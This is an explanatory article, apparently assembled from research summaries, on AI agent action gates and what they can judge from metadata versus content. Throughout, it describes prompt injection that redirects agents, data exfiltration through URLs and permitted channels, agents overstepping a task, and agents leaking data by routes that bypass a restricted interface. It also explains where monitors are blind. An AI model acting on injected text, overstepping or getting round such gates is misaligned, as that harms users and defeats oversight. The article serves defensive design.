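# How much an action gate can judge about an AI agent's request without seeing its content

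## What an action gate is and what it can see

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, carries out tasks by using other software. At each step, the model can ask for a tool to run, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or pay a bill. This request is a tool call, and it consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs to run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly as any request by a model that makes an outside system read, write, send or compute something, which includes both looking up a calendar entry and wiring money.

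An action gate is a component outside the agent that allows each tool call, blocks it or escalates it to a person before it takes effect. The gate sits outside because a language model makes mistakes and other people's text can mislead it, so its choice to call a tool should not count as permission to do so. Surapani and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the model proposes actions and the surrounding system authorises them. Such gates are now ordinary software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company made one the default in most plans of its programming agent in August 2026. The gate replaces most of the prompts that used to ask the user for approval.

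Action gates vary widely in how much of a request they read. Some decide from metadata alone, which is everything about the request except its content: the requester, tool, destination, size, time, permissions and labels. Others also read the content, meaning the text, file, query or command it carries.

### The path of one request

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to email the March invoices to the firm's outside accountant. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe step by step how the open-source runtime they built, the software that connects a model to its tools, handles such an instruction.

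The runtime first assembles the model's input: the owner's instruction, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a final answer or with one or more proposed tool calls. Here it would probably propose a file search, receive the result, and then propose an email. The runtime puts each proposal into a standard form, which Jin and colleagues write as

p = ⟨id, n, a, c, m⟩

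where *id* is a tracking number, *n* the tool's name, *a* the arguments, *c* the installed capability that the name refers to, and *m* the metadata used for permission checks. For the accountant's email, *n* is the email tool, and *a* holds the recipient, the subject line, the message and the file to attach.

The tool, the arguments, the session state and the policy in force then determine whether the gate returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". Built-in safety checks run before any user-set rules, and a malformed call or an unknown tool fails. On "allow", the tool runs, and the runtime cleans up the result and adds it to the model's input for the next step. On "prompt", a person confirms or cancels. On "deny", nothing runs and the model receives a refusal message.

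An agent can still finish its task after the gate refuses a request. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a payment in which planted text has led an agent to name the wrong payee. The gate blocks the transfer and returns a warning in place of the tool's result, and the agent can still make the legitimate payment with a new call.

The gate can also decide after an action has started. The design in *Kairos* (2026) lets an action begin in confinement and holds back its effects, because the decision only has to come before something irreversible happens, such as an email leaving the system. Waiting helps because some facts about an action do not exist until it has started to run.

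### Four levels of visibility

A second request could come from the same agent in the same session, call the same email tool, and go to the same accountant at the same time of day, with an attachment of the same size. But the attached file could contain staff salaries and bank details, which the owner never asked anyone to send.

A gate that reads only metadata sees the same facts about both emails, so any fixed rule gives both the same answer. It can still, for example, stop mail to unknown addresses or cap the number of messages per hour, but it cannot allow the invoices and block the salaries. Permissions do not help much either. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical permission such as "email.send" specifies neither the recipient nor any limit on the content.

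One level up, the gate also reads argument values, the short fields that accompany a call, such as an amount or a file path. A rule against mailing anything from the payroll folder catches the second email if the salaries are stored there, but misses it if the email uses a copy that somebody saved among the invoices. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification that works largely at this level. It compares values such as amount, currency and recipient with declared limits, and would refuse a $500 charge from an agent with a $100 limit. Uchibeke acknowledges that the system "evaluates actions, not content".

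A gate with full content can open the attachment and find salaries, but it also needs the owner's instruction, because an accountant who also runs the payroll may be entitled to see them. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a language model that receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's declared format and notes on its effects. Complete arguments don't always include the full content, because an argument may be only the path to a file.

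Observed effects are what the action changes, reads or sends once it runs. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentSpy* why the request may not reveal them. When an agent runs a helper script, its own log records one command but none of the files the script opens or the hosts it contacts. Their tool therefore records system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and network traffic from outside the agent. In the accountant case, such a record would show which file the email tool opened, and it would expose a faulty tool that sent a copy of every message to a third address. It would not by itself show whether the file held salaries or invoices, because recording that a program opened a file does not reveal the file's contents. Effects and content are separate kinds of evidence, and a gate may have access to only one of them.

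*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the condition under which approving a request amounts to approving its effects. Let Req(*a*) be the protected effects that the gate has verified as requested by action *a*, and Eff(*S*, *a*) the effects that *a* actually produces when the system is in state *S*. The approval is sound only if

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*),

that is, if nothing happens beyond what the gate checked. An update to the email tool can break this condition while the request stays the same to the last character.

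What a gate can see also depends on where it sits. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from right beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. A gate near the model can see the task well but enforces weakly, because a call may bypass it. Near the service, it can reliably stop the action but often sees little more than whose credentials came with the call.

### Where metadata shades into content

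*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) divides each event in an agent system into a payload and an envelope, which holds the event's source, kind, time and scope. With a paper letter, the division is physical. American surveillance law developed from that division and protects the inside of a letter more strongly than the outside. In 2016, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues argued in *It's Too Complicated* that the division no longer holds on the internet. Their plainest example is that an email has two sender lines, one that the mail servers use and one that the reader sees, and the two can differ. The reader treats the second line as an address, but the servers treat it as part of the contents.

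Tool calls have the same problem. The accountant's address is metadata because it is the email's destination, but it reaches the gate as an argument that the model wrote, so even a metadata-only gate has to read that argument.

Web addresses are harder still because they can contain content. As Bellovin and colleagues show, a search query can appear in the address of the results page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can get an agent to load an address containing private data, then read the data in the website's logs. A list of trusted sites helps only partly, since many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI therefore has an address load automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent tries another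 site or the user gets a warning. The check uses the whole address without interpreting it, so it falls somewhere between a metadata rule and a content review.

System designers also deliberately move the line between content and metadata. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Under its earlier versions, a gateway had to inspect the body of a message to identify which tool a request called. Its July 2026 release puts the tool's name in a header, a labelled line outside the body, so that a gateway can authorise the call without opening the body. Servers reject a request whose header and body disagree. A draft page of the protocol also lets a tool's developer mark arguments to be copied into headers, but warns against marking passwords or personal data, because every machine along the way can read a header. A delivery region may therefore be content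 in one company's system and metadata in another's. Who writes such a field, and whether they could have falsified it, matters at least as much as whether the field is content or metadata.

### Why an agent makes a harmful request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes, any of which could have put the salary file in the accountant's email. The agent may understand the task but overstep by doing more than the user would approve, perhaps attaching salaries because it thinks the accountant will want them eventually. It may make a mistake, for example if two files are both called "March". It may have suffered a prompt injection, in which instructions that somebody placed in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming invoice, redirect it from its user's task. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not see this last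 cause in practice at the time of the post, though it tests every model for it.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority acts for someone who lacks it.

The gate does not need to identify which of the four causes applies, because it should block the email in every case. The cause does matter to anyone evaluating a gate. An attacker has a reason to make the request look ordinary, unlike an agent that mixes up two files, so a good record against honest mistakes is only weak evidence of how well a gate stops attacks.

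### Counting a gate's mistakes

A gate can fail in two directions. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Take an invented month in which a gate handles 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful:

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | 10 | 50 |
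| Harmless requests | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false-negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Even at that low rate, 19 of the 59 blocked requests, almost a third, were harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. Harmful requests are usually far rarer than one in twenty, which would make that share even larger at the same error rates.

Many gates compute a score for each request and block everything above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harm and more legitimate work, so the two rates trade off against each other. Researchers who want to compare scores without fixing a threshold use AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

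AUROC = P(*s*(harmful) > *s*(harmless)) + ½ P(*s*(harmful) = *s*(harmless))

A perfect AUROC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the accountant pair, a metadata-only gate gives both emails the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The same gate could do very well on a test in which most harmful emails go to strange addresses. An AUROC therefore means little unless you know how the testers chose their harmless cases.

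### Reasons to withhold content, and to show it

Privacy is the most obvious reason to keep content from a gate. A gate that opens every attachment is one more place salary data could leak from, especially if an outside company runs it.

Encryption can keep content from a gate even when no one has decided to withhold it. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring tool, has to intercept encrypted traffic to read what passes between an agent and its model, but it can follow the agent's system calls without doing so. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning before returning it.

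Delay is a weaker objection to screening by a model than it first appears. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the Open Agent Passport, reports a median of 53 milliseconds per rule-based decision, which falls within the 50 to 200 milliseconds he gives for screening by a model. The 53-millisecond figure leaves out the user's network connection to the service, and the version that ran locally took 174 milliseconds. Computing time is a stronger objection, because a model that reads every call in full uses more of it with each call. Anthropic reduces this use by exempting read-only tools and edits inside the user's project. Every other call gets a quick yes-or-no check, and only the calls flagged there get a second check with written reasoning.

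One reason to withhold content from a gate is that, if the gate is itself a language model, text that misled the agent may mislead it too. Anthropic's gate therefore reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where injected instructions arrive, or the agent's own prose, which might persuade the gate to be lenient. Anthropic acknowledges a limitation: if the agent cancels a job that the user did not name, the gate cannot tell whether the job's number came from a real query or was made up. The accountant pair shows another limitation. A gate built this way would see the owner's instruction and the email command, but not the contents of a file the agent had found, so although it reads some content, it would still have to judge the salary email largely by the file's name.

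The one reason to show content despite all this is that the harm may be only in the content. Surapani and colleagues describe an email call that passes every check on the form of its arguments while its body carries customer data from a different task. OpenAI built a check to address the same concern. It detects when information that the assistant learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The draft page of the Model Context Protocol also advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, so that they can catch accidental or deliberate data leaks.

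## What theory says about deciding from metadata alone

A metadata-only gate cannot distinguish the invoice email from the salary email, so it can only allow both, block both or choose at random. These options are equally bad when measured by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. If the gate blocks any request that looks like these two with probability *q*, its false-positive rate on the pair is *q* and its false-negative rate is 1 − *q*, so the sum is always 1. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of accuracy in *ResidualAuth*: if two equally likely cases look the same and need opposite answers, a yes-or-no decider gets half of them right on average.

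Real traffic is usually less extreme. Some harmful emails go to addresses that almost never receive harmless ones, and a gate can block emails to those addresses while stopping few harmless ones. The gate's overall performance depends on how much the metadata of harmful requests overlaps with that of harmless ones.

### The smallest possible error

Statisticians measure this overlap with the total variation distance. For any set of metadata values, such as "all addresses outside the firm", some share of harmful requests and some share of harmless requests fall in the set. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two shares across all possible sets. It is 0 if harmful and harmless requests have the same distribution of metadata, and 1 if they never have a value in common.

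A fixed rule for a gate is simply a set *B* of metadata values to block. Write P₀(*B*) for the share of harmless requests in that set and P₁(*B*) for the share of harmful ones. The false-positive rate is P₀(*B*), and the false-negative rate is 1 − P₁(*B*). Therefore

false-positive rate + false-negative rate = 1 − (P₁(*B*) − P₀(*B*)) ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, because no set has a larger gap than that. A random rule does no better, since it only averages over fixed ones. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, a set of lecture notes, prove that one rule reaches the bound exactly: block every value that is more common among harmful requests than among harmless ones.

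Take an invented firm whose gate sees only what class of destination an email is going to:

| Destination | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Harmful requests after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Known partner | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New external address | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Partners are more common among the harmful requests by 0.15 and new external addresses by 0.55, so the distance is 0.70. The best rule blocks both classes, which stops 20% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. These two error rates add up to 0.30, which equals 1 − 0.70.

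A firm that can't accept losing a fifth of its legitimate email could block only emails to new external addresses, which stops 5% of harmless requests but misses 40% of harmful ones. If it accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, the lowest miss rate it can get is 30%, by blocking all emails to new external addresses and a random third of those to partners. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal tests, to gates for AI agents and shows that rules of this kind achieve the lowest possible miss rate for each false-positive rate. Adding more models or processing cannot lower that rate further if the information stays the same.

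Suppose that harmful requests start going mostly to ordinary destinations, as in the last column. Attackers might have learned which addresses attract attention, or most of the harm might now come from mixed-up files. The distance drops to 0.10, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.90. The old rule is still the best one available and still blocks 20% of harmless requests, but it now misses 70% of harmful ones. The AUROC of a score that ranks the three classes by risk falls from 0.89 to 0.55, even though the gate and the harmless traffic are unchanged. An error rate measured on one collection of attacks is therefore weak evidence about the error rate on another collection with different metadata.

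### When harmful requests are rare

The bound weighs the two error rates equally, even though harmless requests are far more common. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and follow the original pattern. The best rule catches 9 of the 10 and blocks 1,998 of the 9,990 harmless requests. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a blocked request is harmful:

P(harmful | blocked) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0045,

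or about one in 223. If the gate escalates these requests to a person, that person has to look at 2,007 of them to find nine. For even half of the blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, less than a two-hundredth of what it is.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch for break-ins on computer networks. He found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance, and that the rate they need may be too low to reach.

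Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much harm a leak does compared with stopping a harmless email. Blocking new external addresses catches six harmful emails and stops about 500 harmless ones, or about 83 for each harmful email caught. Blocking known partners as well catches three more harmful emails and stops about another 1,500 harmless ones, or about 500 for each. The firm should add the second block only if a leak would do more harm than stopping 500 harmless emails. If a leak would do less harm than stopping 83, the firm would do better with no gate.

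### What more information can change

An obvious remedy is to let the gate see more. Ray proves that adding to the information an ideal decider has never raises the lowest false-positive rate it can achieve at a given miss rate, because it can ignore whatever it doesn't need. A real reviewer may not be able to, and extra text can mislead one that would have decided correctly without it. The theorem therefore supports giving a gate more information only as far as the gate can use it well.

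Sometimes what separates a harmful request from a harmless one is where the instruction came from, which is metadata rather than content. Ray took the final tool call from 123 task plans in AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, and made two versions of each case. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorised version it came from a tool's output. The call and the instruction were the same in both, character for character, so a judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. When Ray supplied the context as well, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, and one with 3 billion did so in 56%.

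These results also treat each decision as a separate event, whereas an agent reacts to a refusal. Ray constructs two systems with identical gate scores and agents that behave identically until a request is blocked. One agent then stops safely, while the other makes a new harmful request. No test on recorded requests can distinguish the two systems. The effect also appeared in live runs. In 389 paired tasks with the smaller model as the gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it.

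### Whose authority a request uses

Around 1977, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, destroyed the company's billing information while working exactly as its programmers intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file there. The billing file was in SYSX too. A user who had learned its name gave that name for the debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

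The compiler had authority from two sources. Its licence let it write statistics, and the user running it lent it the right to write the user's files. A request to open a file specified the program, the file and the operation, but not which authority the compiler was using. Checking the compiler's permission therefore gave an accurate "yes" whether it was doing its own bookkeeping or following a user's instruction, even though in the second case the user's permission was the one that mattered.

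Hardy explains the problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need updating whenever somebody added another. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The engineers then let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

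An agent with access to its owner's email account is in the compiler's position when it reads text that other people wrote. A gate that checks whether the agent may send email gets the same answer whether the owner asked for the message or a sentence in an incoming invoice prompted it. An origin label, which the system attaches to a value to record where it came from, would supply the missing information.

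Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user who was not allowed to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. The compiler would have to use a specific capability for each write instead of a file name, so it could not confuse its own authority with the user's.

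*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) shows the value of building a limit into the request itself. In one version of its experiment, a tool let agents choose which property's data to read, and they obtained data across properties 26 times through ordinary-looking requests. Adding an instruction not to do so brought the count to zero in 33 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. In another version, the interface had no way to express a request for another property's data. Of 56 agents, 24 made an observable attempt, and none succeeded through the interface. Twelve leaks still occurred, all by routes that bypassed the interface, so this kind of limit protects only the interface it is built into.

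In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks, for programs in a simplified language, and proved that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. A capability also permits bad uses of legitimate authority along with good ones. For example, an owner might give the agent one capability to read the invoice folder and another to write to the accountant. If somebody has saved a copy of the salaries in that folder, the agent can send them to the accountant without exceeding either capability.

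A record of everyone's current permissions may not be enough to determine what should happen when one is withdrawn. Choi and colleagues compare two histories. In one, an organisation authorises Agent 1 to export data, and Agent 1 passes the right on to Agent 2. In the other, the organisation has also authorised Agent 2 directly. Both agents may export data in either history. When the organisation withdraws Agent 1's right, Agent 2 loses its own right in the first history and keeps it in the second. A gate that had stored only who could do what could not tell the two histories apart, so it could not determine whether Agent 2 should keep its right.

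The amount of hidden history grows quickly with the number of agents. For *N* agents below the organisation and one right, Choi and colleagues prove that at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can match on who can pass authority to whom but differ in what later withdrawals do. With ten agents, the gate has to remember at least 45 separate yes-or-no facts. It could get them all from a complete record of grants, without reading the content of any request.

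### Data leaving through a permitted channel

Even if every permission check works, a program with legitimate access to data can pass it on. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it doesn't send the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem.

Lampson sorted possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for the service, which has to reach the program's owner. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's influence on how fast the rest of the system runs.

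The salary email leaks information through a legitimate channel. Like the bill, it has an approved sender, recipient and purpose, but its content is the problem. A metadata-only gate could prevent the leak only by blocking all email to the accountant.

Lampson's simplest solution, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He thought it quite impractical, and an agent under that rule could not use tools. A milder rule requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. For an agent, that means confining the email tool and anything the tool calls.

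For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For example, a customer can calculate the bill from published prices, so the program can't affect the amount. The equivalent for the accountant would be an email whose recipient, text and attachment the owner has fixed in advance, so the agent can only trigger it. The gate would not need to read such an email, because the agent could not have put anything in it.

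Where masking is too inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting how much a channel can carry. He estimated that a strict format would cut the leak through a bill to a few bits or tens of bits. A tool that accepts only one of eight fixed replies can carry at most three bits per call in its text, although the timing and number of calls can carry more. An email with free text and an attachment can carry the entire payroll. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

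### Rules that a gate can enforce completely

Some rules don't depend on content, and a gate can enforce those without error. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules can be enforced by a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor can base its decisions on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

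Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid some bad event. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Access control qualifies because the violation occurs when someone attempts a forbidden operation. A rule that nobody may be shut out of a resource forever doesn't qualify, because a user who has waited any length of time could still get access later. Rules about information flow don't qualify either, because whether information has flowed from *x* to *y* depends partly on what would have happened in other runs.

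One of Schneider's examples forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Once the agent reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and refuses every attempt to send. It needs only the type of each step, so it can work entirely on metadata. But it also refuses harmless messages. The owner's agent has to open the March invoices before it can attach them, so this rule would stop the email the owner asked for. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow in fact enforce a stricter rule of this sort, which also forbids some harmless behaviour.

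Ray extends the analysis to gates for tool calls, whose effects may be irreversible, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. The gate can fully enforce two of the assistant's rules from metadata. The first keeps total transfers to any one recipient below a daily cap, which requires a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock. The second forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user withdraws access. A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The gate can check the list exactly, but determining whether the text contains personal data requires a fallible judge.

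This is consistent with the error bound. Under a payment cap, "harmful" means over the limit, and a request over the limit never has the same amount and running total as one below it. The total variation distance between the two kinds of request is therefore 1, and the smallest possible error is 0. This result holds only for harm as the rule defines it, which excludes a below-cap payment to a fraudster.

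It also holds only if the fields are true. Schneider requires the monitor's input to be correct and complete. A rule about sending works only if its definition covers every way to send, including any deep inside the system. If a helper script can open its own network connection, a gate that counts only email calls as sending will miss anything the script sends that way. A cap on payments fails if the amount that reaches the gate differs from the amount that reaches the bank.

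To enforce a rule that spans several calls, a gate also needs a record of the earlier calls. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable alone but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. With no gate, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A gate that compared each action with the declared purpose still left 20 violations. A gate that added up the disclosures left no violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

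### Why one call cannot settle where information flows

A running total doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard formal account of what it means for information not to flow, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. Noninterference requires, for every *w* and every user *u* in the second group, that

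output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *p*(*w*).

The definition compares the real run with one in which the first group did nothing. A single tool call is part of only one run, so it cannot show whether the output would have been different in the other.

Strict noninterference would forbid most useful work, since the owner wants the accountant's inbox to depend on the invoices. Pandey and colleagues use a looser version in which the purpose of a task determines what an agent's messages may depend on. Let low(*t*) be the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs in run *t*, hi(*t*) the sensitive context that the agent can read, *D* the part of that context which the purpose allows it to use, and α(obs(*t*)) the part of its output that matters to the policy. Any two runs *t* and *t*′ must then satisfy

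if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free but the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Neither offer looks unusual on its own, since both slots are free. But if the interview caused the change, the offer reveals something about it.

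Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. A single run always complies because it agrees with itself, so a monitor that never flags compliant behaviour has to let every run through. The proof doesn't depend on what the monitor can see within the run, so it applies to a reviewer with the full text of every message as well as to a metadata-only gate.

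Nine language models then judged the scheduling example one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked it. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in three trials, close to its result on a harmless control, which it blocked in one of 30 trials. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider every time, so they were not simply lenient. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the difference in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

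If an agent behaves partly at random, comparing two runs does not establish whether its choices depend on the hidden reason, because it might have picked slot 11 by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can establish this with certainty, though more runs give stronger statistical evidence. That leaves a gate's operator three ways to detect this kind of leak: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline under varied conditions, or compare runs while the agent is working.

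Operators can also prevent the leak instead of detecting it. If the component that writes the proposal receives only the free and busy times, its choice of slot cannot depend on the interview. Pandey and colleagues note that this takes an extra run and keeps the assistant from using the hidden context helpfully, such as by leaving a gap after a difficult meeting.

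## What older security controls achieved without reading content

Only evidence from working systems can show how much the metadata of harmful and harmless requests overlaps in practice. Action gates for AI agents are too new to have a long record, but other security controls have judged activity from its metadata since the 1990s. Some monitor encrypted network traffic or the requests programs make to the operating system, while others try to stop sensitive data from leaving an organisation.

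### Malware in encrypted traffic

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, hides what two computers send each other, but an observer can still see the size, direction and timing of each packet. A connection opens with a handshake, in which the program that starts it lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. In the 2010s, programs sent this list unencrypted.

Anderson, Paul and McGrew (2016), in *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)*, collected 225,740 encrypted connections from malware running on isolated test machines and compared them with 225,000 from a company network with about 500 users. One classifier used only the shape of the traffic, such as the number of bytes, the size and spacing of the first 50 packets, and how often each byte value appeared in the encrypted data. A second also used the handshake.

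The first classifier correctly classified 98.9% of the connections and the second 99.6%. The gap was much wider when false alarms had to be rare. With only one allowed for every 10,000 correct detections, the first classifier found 1.3% of the malicious connections and the second found 92.8%. This stricter test is closer to real use, because half the connections in the study were malicious, whereas very few are on a working network.

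The handshake helped because it gives clues to the software behind a connection. Most malware used older and weaker encryption methods than the company's programs did. A family called Virlock offered the same outdated list every time, and both classifiers caught all of its connections. Another family, Dridex, varied its list and offered modern methods. The training data contained no Dridex samples, and the classifier that used only the shape of the traffic caught just 16.5% of its connections. Adding the handshake raised this to 78.5%. The researchers then inspected Dridex's connections by hand and added whether the server had signed its own security certificate, which raised the rate to 97.9%. They chose that addition because of what they had seen in Dridex, so the 97.9% is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch another unfamiliar family.

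The test machines also ran Windows XP, so part of the classifier's success may have come from recognising an old operating system. Without the connections that matched XP's standard list, the 92.8% fell to 87.2%. Anderson and colleagues add that malware could imitate a popular browser, although this would take continual work. Handshakes have also become less revealing since 2016. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a recent TLS extension that encrypts the server's name, though the server's address may still reveal it.

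### Topics of encrypted conversations

Metadata can also reveal something about the content. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption preserves the differences in length between the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use packet sizes and timing to infer the topic of a user's question. For each of 28 models, they sent 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They kept 20 of the phrasings out of training to test their classifiers.

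Each classifier's score was its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really were about money laundering, averaged over all possible catch rates. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In real traffic, few people ask about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they estimated that a classifier could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They are right to advise reading this projection conservatively. To find a fifth of the targets and be right in even half of its alarms, a classifier could raise only one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations. The test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, which is too few to measure a rate that low.

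Later work found that encrypted traffic leaks other information too. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models. From packet sizes, directions and timing, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and put the user's question into one of six categories, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7% accuracy. It also sorted the work of teams of agents into ten types of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. In every test, the right answer was one of the categories the classifier had trained on, which makes the problem easier than it would be on an open network.

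An eavesdropper using such a classifier can pick out only one target conversation in five and still learn who is discussing the topic, but a gate with the same detection rate would let 80% of harmful requests through. A gate also needs finer distinctions, because a classifier that can tell accounting from programming would still put the invoice email and the salary email in the same category.

Whoever produces the traffic can also change its shape. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: random padding, sending several pieces at once and inserting dummy packets. Each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on a model that was hard to protect, though dummy packets lowered it by up to 18 points on others. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have deployed defences, and there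 was no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

### Standard detectors and agent traffic

The security tools that companies already run may not detect what a purpose-built classifier can. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, September 2026) tested two common ones, Suricata and RITA, on simulated traffic between agents and remote tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Suricata compared the traffic with 44,236 rules for known attack patterns. RITA scores traffic from 0 to 1 for beaconing, the regular check-ins that malware makes with the people who control it.

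Sohail simulated eleven traffic profiles: seven from agents, two from malware, one from a person browsing and one from ordinary automation. Each ran five times for 60 seconds with encryption, with a company proxy decrypting the traffic for inspection, and with no encryption. RITA scored every profile 0.0 in all three conditions. Suricata raised alerts only on two unencrypted agent profiles, averaging 0.25 per run, because the traffic generator had left out a standard header.

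RITA scored the malware profiles at zero too, so the agents' zeros are weak evidence of a blind spot. The malware profiles produced fewer than 12 connection records per run, and RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few records to calculate a score. The experiment therefore can't show whether RITA distinguishes agents from malware, or how it would score a full day's traffic. Sohail attributes the agents' zeros to the irregular pauses while a model generates its next step. That is plausible, but the agents' runs were just as short, so a lack of records could also explain their zeros.

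None of the simulated tool calls did any harm either, so the test cannot measure a false-negative rate. It does show that access to content is not enough. In the two conditions where Suricata could read the traffic, tool names and arguments were visible, but its rules described known malware and could not be used to judge a tool call.

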